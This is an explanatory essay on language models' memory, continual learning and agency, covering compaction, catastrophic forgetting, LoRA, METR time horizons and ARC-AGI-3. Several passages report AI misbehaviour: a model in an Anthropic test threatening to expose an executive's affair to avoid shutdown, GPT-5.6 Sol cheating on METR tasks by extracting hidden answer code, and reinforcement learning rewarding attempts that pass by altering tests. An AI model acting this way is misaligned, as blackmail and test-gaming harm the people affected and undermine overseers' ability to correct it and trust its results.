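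Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. A suitable classical planner can prove that no shorter plan exists, but a language model's answer comes without such a proof. Classical planners can also run on far less hardware. The classical planner LAMA uses one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory.

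A language model's main advantage is that it can start from an ordinary request, without an expert to write the rules in a planner's formal language. But Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a formal description that included every object, rule and goal. Someone organising an office move has to discover most of these along the way. The research organisation METR uses a "time horizon" to measure how well AI agents handle long jobs of that kind, which depends on agency as well as planning.

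## Memory and learning after training

An assistant that organises an office move over several weeks has to remember what the landlord agreed to in the first week, and it should deal with the tenth supplier better than it dealt with the first. Critics say that language models can do neither properly, because their weights stop changing when training ends.

### Where a language model can hold information

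Information that is in neither the weights nor the context window has to go in an outside store, such as a file of notes, a saved summary or a searchable collection of documents. The network can't read this store directly, so software has to find the relevant passage and paste it into the context window, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to Transformer's January 2026 overview *Teaching AI to learn*, when Claude seems to remember things about its users, it is only consulting a separate database of information from earlier chats.

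The weights and the context window store text very differently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), compared them for Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024:

Training: 70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Context: 320 kilobytes per token ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

The second figure is the size of the KV cache, the numbers that attention heads store for each token so that later tokens can use them. It is about 35 million times the first figure. This ratio overstates the difference in useful information, since 17 bits are enough to specify which of Llama 3's 128,000 or so possible tokens appeared. But it helps explain why a model can quote a document in its context window exactly but often gets the details of its training text wrong.

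Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" and compares the context window to working memory. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he says that a model asked about a book usually gives a roughly right answer, but gives a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

Storing a million tokens precisely, at 320 kilobytes each, would take about 320 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as Llama 3's weights. Newer designs compress the cache or read only parts of it, but a longer context still takes more computing resources.

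### What survives when a conversation ends

| Where the information is | How new information gets in | What happens after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train the network further | They stay as they were |
| Context window | The user, the model or a tool adds text | It empties, though software can supply the text again |
| Outside store | The model or its harness saves something | It remains until someone deletes it |

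Praising or correcting a chatbot doesn't change its weights. Its developer may use the conversation to train a later model, but the user can't count on that.

A long task can also outgrow the context window. Suppose an assistant that maintains an online shop's software uses 200,000 tokens a day and has a window of one million tokens. The window is full after five days. The harness then has the model write a summary of, say, 5,000 tokens, or one for every 200 in the original, and clears the rest. Developers call this compaction.

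On the second day, the assistant made the checkout faster by saving prices instead of looking them up each time. Foreign customers then paid at the previous day's exchange rate, so the assistant went back to looking up every price. The summary records that the checkout looks up every price, but leaves out why. On the eighth day, the assistant notices the slow code and starts saving prices again. The full record may still be on disk, but nothing in the summary gives the assistant a reason to search it.

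Patel (2025) describes a similar experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the explanation. Repeated summaries make this worse. If each one keeps 90% of the important details from the last, only 59% remain after five rounds.

### The comparison with amnesia

People with anterograde amnesia can't form lasting new memories, although they keep many old ones. Transformer uses Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, as an analogy for a chatbot with notes. Leonard has this condition and tattoos clues on his body. He can check what he wrote, but he can't remember writing it.

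Henry Molaison is the best-known real case of amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, along with nearby tissue. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and recall his childhood, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex (most of the brain's outer layer) learns gradually. Karpathy thinks the standard design for language models resembles a piece of cortex, but sees no obvious equivalent of a hippocampus.

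The comparison fits a model without notes quite well, because such a model keeps its old knowledge but loses each new conversation. But the model's working memory is much larger than a person's. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts human working memory at about ten items, whereas a million-token window can hold several novels. An agent can also read its notes far faster than Leonard can read his tattoos.

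A more important difference is that Molaison could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember trying it before. A chatbot with notes is nearly the opposite, since it can look up that it did a task yesterday without having become any better at it.

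Amnesia also differs from the injuries in the speech-centre comparison. Molaison still scored above average on an intelligence test after the operation that caused his amnesia. A lack of lasting memory is a serious handicap in most jobs, but it doesn't show that a system can't reason or that it knows nothing except language.

### Why developers freeze the weights

The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it learns something new. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes. A network with only two weights is enough to show it:

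output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, so the network correctly answers 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when they are 1 and 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3. The network then gets the old question wrong, answering 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training will reach them only if it includes both examples.

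Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. Developers usually guard against it by mixing old material with the new. Transformer says that they have to retrain a model on everything it has already learned, but one of its readers objected that this is an exaggeration. Developers can continue training an existing model with only a sample of the old data. This makes an update cheaper, but it still requires a planned training run and doesn't happen after each conversation.

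Personal weights would also be expensive. A full copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a server works efficiently partly because it can run many people's requests through the same weights at once. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost by leaving the original weights W alone and training a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Transformer likens a LoRA adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes, but no reasonable number of them would turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

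Safety is another reason to keep a model's weights frozen after release. Developers test a model before release, and the results apply to the weights they tested. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Users could also teach such a model things its developer wouldn't want, by accident or on purpose. Frozen weights prevent that, but a user can still mislead the model within a conversation.

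### Learning on the job

By June 2025, Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he thought impressive, but complained that they never got better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could also improve within a session, and began to make good suggestions for the next paragraph after he had rewritten several of its earlier ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

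Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He thought there was an even chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

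Two well-known AI forecasters replied to him. Daniel Kokotajlo put the date for the same even chance at the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up the research needed to solve the problem. Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something has gone well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could in principle do too. In his view, AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but these were differences of degree. He also pointed out that agents in 2025 failed at many programming tasks that take a person three hours. Lack of experience in the job was probably not the obstacle in those tasks, which is evidence that memory doesn't explain every failure.

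Karpathy thinks people move the day's experience from working memory into lasting memory during sleep, and that language models have no such stage. Adding one would mean reviewing what happened, selecting what matters and training it into the model's weights, perhaps as a small LoRA adapter for each person. He considers this difficult but possible, and in October 2025 he guessed that fixing this and the other weaknesses of AI agents would take about a decade.

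Karpathy's experience suggests that a large context window isn't always enough. While writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, he used his own method to coordinate several processors. The models kept suggesting the standard method because it was so common in their training data. He suspects that models rely too much on what they have memorised, and would like to remove some of that knowledge while keeping their ability to solve problems.

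Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a more radical objection. He thinks learning means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, and that it never stops. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that language models learn from examples of what people said, which they won't have once they are in use. They may be able to state what they expect a user to reply, but he says a different reply doesn't surprise them, in the sense that their weights don't change.

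Patel replied that a model can notice an error and change its approach within a session, and that reinforcement learning gives models a clear goal in mathematics. Sutton answered that you can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but have to learn the consequences of acting in the world. Sutton's description fits pretraining better than current models, which also train on the results of running their own code. But that training ends before release too, so his point about surprise still applies.

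Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defend their view with what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation. Preparation can't cover everything, so an agent has to keep adapting to the part of the world it is in. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but they can learn to over two or three years by watching their feet.

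This is a good argument for continued learning, but it doesn't show that language models are the wrong place to start. Sutton accepts that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. He objects that researchers who start that way have tended to become attached to the human knowledge, which is a claim about researchers rather than networks.

### The case for long contexts and good notes

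Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks learning after training may not be necessary. In a February interview with Patel (2026), he compared learning within the context window to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, and a new programmer may take six months to understand a company's code, which a model can read straight away. Amodei said broad training and long contexts might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He wasn't certain, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

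Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. A video editor's understanding of an audience isn't written down. He also said that models get worse when their contexts become very long. Amodei said this happens because models are trained on shorter texts than they later have to handle, and called longer contexts an engineering problem. Amodei has a financial interest in the answer because Anthropic sells these models, but both men's examples support the difference between programming and video editing.

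*When Memories Get Good* works out how notes might replace changes to the weights. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context window, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. Suppose it has a million-token window, reserves half for the current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each of ten tasks a day:

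(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The online shop's assistant kept everything, so it filled the same window in five days. The notes would fill the window after 50 days, and by then the developer may have released a new model that can shorten them or has a longer window. If the model used only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it could continue for 500 days.

The essay accepts that current notes are often poor, because a model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. It suggests training models directly to write and use notes. One copy would do a task and write notes, and the next would use them on another task. The score would depend on both copies' results, with a penalty for long notes. Most later tasks would be similar to the first, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The essay calls this a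 sketch and reports no experiment.

Others defend weaker versions of the idea. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues only that AI would transform the world even without continual learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* agrees that continual learning matters, but says a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

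By June 2026 Patel had considered this reply and still disagreed. He argued that a cache that grows with every experience would become impossibly large, and that people don't learn that way. They forget most of what happened and keep a few lessons, which helps them to generalise. He also thinks developers are wasting their best data. They use between 30% and 50% of their computing power to run models for users. This exposes the models to real mistakes and real workplaces, but their weights aren't updated as a result.

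### Remembering facts and acquiring skills

Notes work best for facts. If a customer wants letters in German, it makes little difference whether that preference is in the weights or in a file, as long as the model reads the file. Skills are harder to write down. Patel's editors might be able to list some rules for choosing a good clip, but probably not everything they consider.

The distinction isn't absolute, because models can learn from examples in their context window. A harness could save 50 clips that Patel accepted and 50 that he rejected, instead of a description of his taste, and a model might choose better after reading them. An agent can also save a program it wrote and rerun it, which preserves an ability without changing any weights. But examples help only if the network can already extract the pattern, and saved programs are limited to tasks that code can do.

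Most tests of chatbot memory are about facts. *LongMemEval* (2024) gives an assistant a history of many conversations and then asks questions about them. It tests five abilities: finding information, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about when things happened, noticing that an earlier fact has changed, and declining to answer if the history doesn't contain the answer. Commercial assistants and long-context models of the time did much worse than they should have. They improved when the researchers divided sessions into smaller pieces, added extracted facts to the search index, and used dates to narrow the search.

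*Beyond Recall* (May 2026) reports that published results on *LongMemEval* range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. The results show that current memory products retrieve most of the facts tested but still miss many. They can't be used to rank the products, because changing the model can raise the score as much as improving the memory system.

*Beyond Recall* also points out that every correct answer in *LongMemEval* is something somebody literally said in an earlier conversation. An assistant could get full marks without being able to predict how its user would approach a new problem. The paper proposes its own method for making such predictions, a written description of how a person reasons, so stressing the test's limits helps its case. The criticism is still correct, and applies even more strongly to skills. A test of skill would have to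 check whether an assistant does a job better in its sixth month than in its first.

### Attempts to make models keep learning

Some products update their weights after release. Tab, a feature of the programming tool Cursor, suggests edits and learns from the ones programmers accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and it can learn safely because each update combines many people's choices. Javed considers this real but inefficient continual learning, since someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. In June 2026, Patel knew of no model that had learned different things for different users in this way.

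In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it, and software fine-tunes the model on the list. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write lists that help the updated model answer questions about the passage without seeing it. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on its own material. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones, so SEAL did not solve catastrophic forgetting.

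Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change while the system reads. In simplified form, each change is

M′ = (1 − α)M − θg

M stands for the memory network's current weights and M′ for the updated ones. The gradient g is large when the input differs from the memory network's prediction, so surprising material changes the weights most. θ sets the size of the change, and α sets how much of the old memory fades. The main network stays frozen. Google's researchers reported good results at finding details in texts of more than two million tokens, which tests memory of one long text rather than improvement at a job.

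Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Fast weights take in new information at once, while slow ones change little, which preserves what the network has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". HOPE has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and nobody had tested whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, said he doubted that the method was enough by itself.

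Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the network would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. Javed says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to do this, but they have not yet shown that the methods work at the scale of current language models.

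A method that attracted attention in 2026, on-policy self-distillation, keeps the existing design. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" has the whole of a long work session in its context window, and the "student" has only the task. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

penalty = difference between P(next token | task) and P(next token | task and session)

Suppose the teacher has learned during the session that a supplier always needs an order number, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to asking for one. The student, without the session in its context, assigns 0.1. Training raises the student's probability towards 0.9, so a later copy can ask for the number without the session in its context. Patel likes this method because it needs no outside checker and gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. But it can only pass on what the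 teacher learned in context, and once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's feedback on the rest of that attempt may be of little use.

Patel also describes a more speculative approach that he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. The game-playing system EfficientZero could probably beat a beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, because EfficientZero also played dozens of imagined games for each real step. An office or an election is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Sutton and Javed would accept this kind of practice only if the agent learned the simulation from its own experience and could correct it.

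Forecasts for continual learning vary widely. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In December 2025 Patel expected companies to release something under that name within a year, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also argued that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance to use particular software is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. This argument, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), leaves out the possibility that advance training makes a model competent enough to start learning from real work, a role Patel himself gave it six months later.

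In the system he imagines for the end of 2027, an AI works alongside someone for a week, and that person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the person approves, the developer trains the week's lessons into the shared model, so the model would improve through its work while people still decided which work it learned from.

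## Agency

Toth says that language models have no agency, and Edwards calls them intelligence without agency. Today's agents pursue goals, but somebody gives them those goals. In the system Patel imagines for the end of 2027, a person still decides what work the AI does. Whether Toth and Edwards are right depends partly on what current systems do, and partly on whether pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied counts as agency.

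### Goal-directed behaviour as agency

The weakest common definition of an agent comes from engineering. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A thermostat arguably qualifies, since it measures the temperature and switches on the heating.

According to the philosopher Christian List in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), an intentional agent acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He adapts his test for such agents from Daniel Dennett, who counted anything as an intentional system if people can usefully predict a great deal of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List expects many readers to feel that this makes agency depend on the observer, so he also asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat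 the system as an agent.

An agent that repairs a program meets this criterion fairly easily. Suppose it has been told to make the program's tests pass and has just read that the error is in the payment file. An observer can predict from this that it will open the file, edit it and run the tests again. In principle, a calculation with billions of weights would give the same prediction, but nobody could follow it. A thermostat's behaviour already has a short physical explanation, so talk of beliefs adds nothing.

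*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that "language agents" can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts of those states. These agents are systems that use a language model to act on goals and observations stored as ordinary sentences. A psychofunctionalist, who defines mental states by the roles that psychology discovers for them in humans, might disagree, because these systems work so differently from a human mind internally.

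### Three conditions for autonomous agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a much higher standard for agency in *Transforming Agency*. They start from the idea, common to many definitions, that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They derive three conditions from this idea and use a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model case.

Individuality requires an agent to produce or sustain itself, and so separate itself from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it and the chemicals that keep the metabolism going. A language model depends on people to create and maintain it, and its weights do not change when it is used. It is even unclear whether the agent would be the text moving through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

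Normativity requires the standards of success to come from the agent's own nature. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive, and poison is bad for it because it kills it. A language model's standard of success is a penalty or score that its developers chose, and the model is in no danger if it fails.

Interactional asymmetry requires the agent to be the source of its actions. Reaching for a bicycle meets this condition, but being blown against it by the wind does not. Barandiaran and Almendros say a chatbot mostly fails this condition too, because it waits for a prompt and then responds. They allow that it does better when its output becomes its next input, especially if it also has tools and stored notes.

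Barandiaran and Almendros think agency doesn't require living cells, because a network of habits can also sustain itself and generate norms. For example, one of them struggles to write a sentence correctly because he identifies as a philosopher and wants to make a good contribution. A machine could therefore be an agent in principle, but they conclude that ChatGPT is an automaton for conversation, a "library-that-talks".

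One observation that Barandiaran and Almendros use to support their argument is out of date. They say a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by researchers at METR, attributes much of the progress of AI agents to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that sees a failed test and tries another repair is responding to failure without help from a person. Barandiaran and Almendros can still say that the test, and the rule that passing is good, came from outside the agent.

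A defender of List's view can reply that human goals also came from outside. Nobody chose to like sugar, and much of what adults care about comes from their parents and their society. *Transforming Agency* answers that a living thing has something at stake wherever its goals came from. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an agent must have a stake in its own success.

Performance tests can't settle whether a system has a stake in what it does, since a system without one could do the same job equally well. The question matters for deciding whether a machine has interests or deserves blame, but it has little bearing on how much work the machine can do without supervision. Barandiaran and Almendros treat it as an open empirical question whether language models can operate "as if" they were agents.

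### Mumford's missing frontal lobe

The mathematician David Mumford applies a version of the speech-centre comparison to agency. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (May 2026), he defines agency as the power to act in the real world and writes that today's language models lack a frontal lobe. This is close to the lobotomy image, although he doesn't use it.

Mumford argues from child development. At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have their own beliefs and desires, to remember past events as sequences, and to imagine future ones. Complex plans, with sub-plans and alternatives, come later and mature in adolescence. Meanwhile, the brain is insulating its long-distance fibres with myelin, quickly in the first five years and again in adolescence. The largest group of these fibres connects the sensory areas to the frontal lobe. Human agency therefore takes about 20 years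 to develop, and he thinks an AI office assistant would also have to start as an apprentice, learning its colleagues' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes.

He proposes attaching many agents to one language model. The language model would act as the back of the brain, and each agent would act as a frontal lobe trained for one workplace. He names the design after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. He doubts that deep learning alone is suited to choosing a sequence of actions, and suggests that LeCun's approach, which V-JEPA 2 uses, might be. He expects the hardest part to be finding training data about social situations.

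Mumford's examples don't fit his diagnosis very well. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an office assistant threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. In another, a model running a vending machine received a joke request for a tungsten cube, ordered a stock of cubes, and ran out of money when nobody bought them. Both systems could act, but they failed because they judged poorly what the people around them wanted. The tungsten order also contradicts his statement that language models have not made decisions affecting the real world.

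Mumford's doubt about plans was more convincing before recent models began to solve hard planning problems. The 20-year timetable is also a poor guide for machines, since a child learns from one life while developers can run thousands of copies of a model and train it on all their attempts. He may still be right that agents need social knowledge they can't get from reading.

### How a text predictor comes to act

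Pretraining supplies the first ingredient of agency, a large repertoire of purposeful behaviour. The training text is full of people who complain, negotiate, look for a fault or try to persuade somebody. To predict what they write next, a network has to learn what they are likely to do given what they want. A base model, which has only been pretrained, can continue a detective's notes or a suspect's denials equally well. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured", because it is structured like purposeful action but has no purpose behind it.

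A base model has no stable aim of its own across these characters. Pretraining penalises the network only for how badly it predicts the next token of existing text, so it doesn't reward the network for steering events towards a result. Later training gives a chatbot fairly consistent aims, such as answering the question, though according to Marks and colleagues these aims belong to the Assistant character and perhaps not to the network.

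Reinforcement learning adds pressure to get results. Suppose a model tries to repair the same program eight times and two attempts pass the tests. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method, used for DeepSeek-R1, that compares attempts with one another. In simplified form, the training signal for each attempt is

signal = score − average score of the group

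The two successful attempts each get +0.75 and the other six each get −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If the successful attempts usually included reading the error message and running the tests again, the model will do both more often, without anyone having to label them as good habits.

This works best when software can check the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) quotes a "verifier's rule" that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The method also rewards anything that passes the check, even if it isn't what the developer wanted. If one of the two successful attempts had passed by altering the tests, it would have received the same +0.75.

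The loop of acting and observing adds information that the network can't produce by itself. If someone asks how many orders a shop received yesterday, a model without tools can only guess, while an agent can query the shop's database. The agent can also check what its last action did, although mistakes it doesn't notice can still accumulate.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five things that engineers add to turn a chatbot into an agent: extended memory, instructions to plan, instructions to review its own work, tools, and other agents to work with. Planning and self-review used to depend on prompts from the harness. Developers now train many models to do both, so these abilities are now partly in the model's weights.

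Testing a model without written reasoning gives some idea of how much it can do before any of these additions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a "chain of thought", or intermediate text. It estimates that Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although the model came close to the limit of what the test could measure. The researchers had previously expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. The problems were short and had definite answers, so the result is better evidence about reasoning than about agency, but it shows that the network can do a good deal without a notepad or tools.

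### METR's time horizon

METR measures what agents can do by the length of the tasks they complete. Skilled people first do each task, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve can be written as

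P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. If the curve also held for much shorter tasks, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

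The figure measures how hard a task is, though many people misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% success rate overall doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

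The horizon has grown very quickly. The early figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the later ones from METR and press reports about its work.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
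| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a human work week |

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If an agent completes nearly every task in a test, the results can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

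In June, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons, each treating the cheating differently, that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. It regarded none of them as a robust measure of what the model could do. Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success rewards a skill the task wasn't meant to measure.

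In November, METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

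Models did worse on the new tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The verifier's rule would predict these results. They also give Mumford some support, since he thinks agents lack judgement.

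### Agents in real research

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so that they are fair to agents and to people new to the project. Lee points out that in an ordinary workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. A person who has to define the task, update the goal and judge the result is doing part of the agent's job.

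AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often their agents need human help. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), used a different measure, the share of all tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, this share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

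Unaided agents at OpenAI were therefore completing slightly less than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, while on METR's tasks the company's best model completes about half of those that take a person about a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap when agents must succeed 80% of the time. He calculates that they reach this rate on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

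Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the project could finish much sooner, so a task METR rates at an hour may take that person only a few minutes. Employees also choose to delegate different tasks as models improve, which makes it hard to compare one month with another. Even so, agents need help much more often in real work than one would expect from their benchmark scores.

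The help often concerns what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have been harder to satisfy because they knew their own findings.

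OpenAI's staff similarly credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In pretraining, however, researchers had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

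METR has also compared agents with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, something volunteers had been working on since 2024. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The best agents, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The agents were good value on small budgets, but people achieved more with large ones. Volunteers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, so few easy improvements were left.

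### Games without instructions

Unlike all these tests, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not give the agent a goal. It is a set of small, unfamiliar video games with no instructions. The player has to try things, observe what changes, and work out the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

The test is relevant to the speech-centre comparison because fluent language helps little in a game that nobody has described. The player needs a model of how actions change the game, a plan, some memory of earlier attempts, and goals that it sets along the way. A system that only continues familiar text should do very badly.

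At launch, they all did. The best score, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.50%. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, and the penalty for extra actions is steep. For each level, the basic formula is

score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a system needs 100, the system scores 1% for that level. A system with a very low score may therefore have solved some levels slowly, but 0.50% is still far below human performance.

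Scores then rose within months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported two results for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Both results date from the same day, so the higher score does not reflect later progress. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure for comparisons with other models.

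Changing the harness thus raised the same model's score by 37 points, and a critic can credit that gain to the software rather than the network. But if the standard harness gives every model the same support, differences in software can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Most of that rise must come from the models, through better training, more reasoning before each move, or both.

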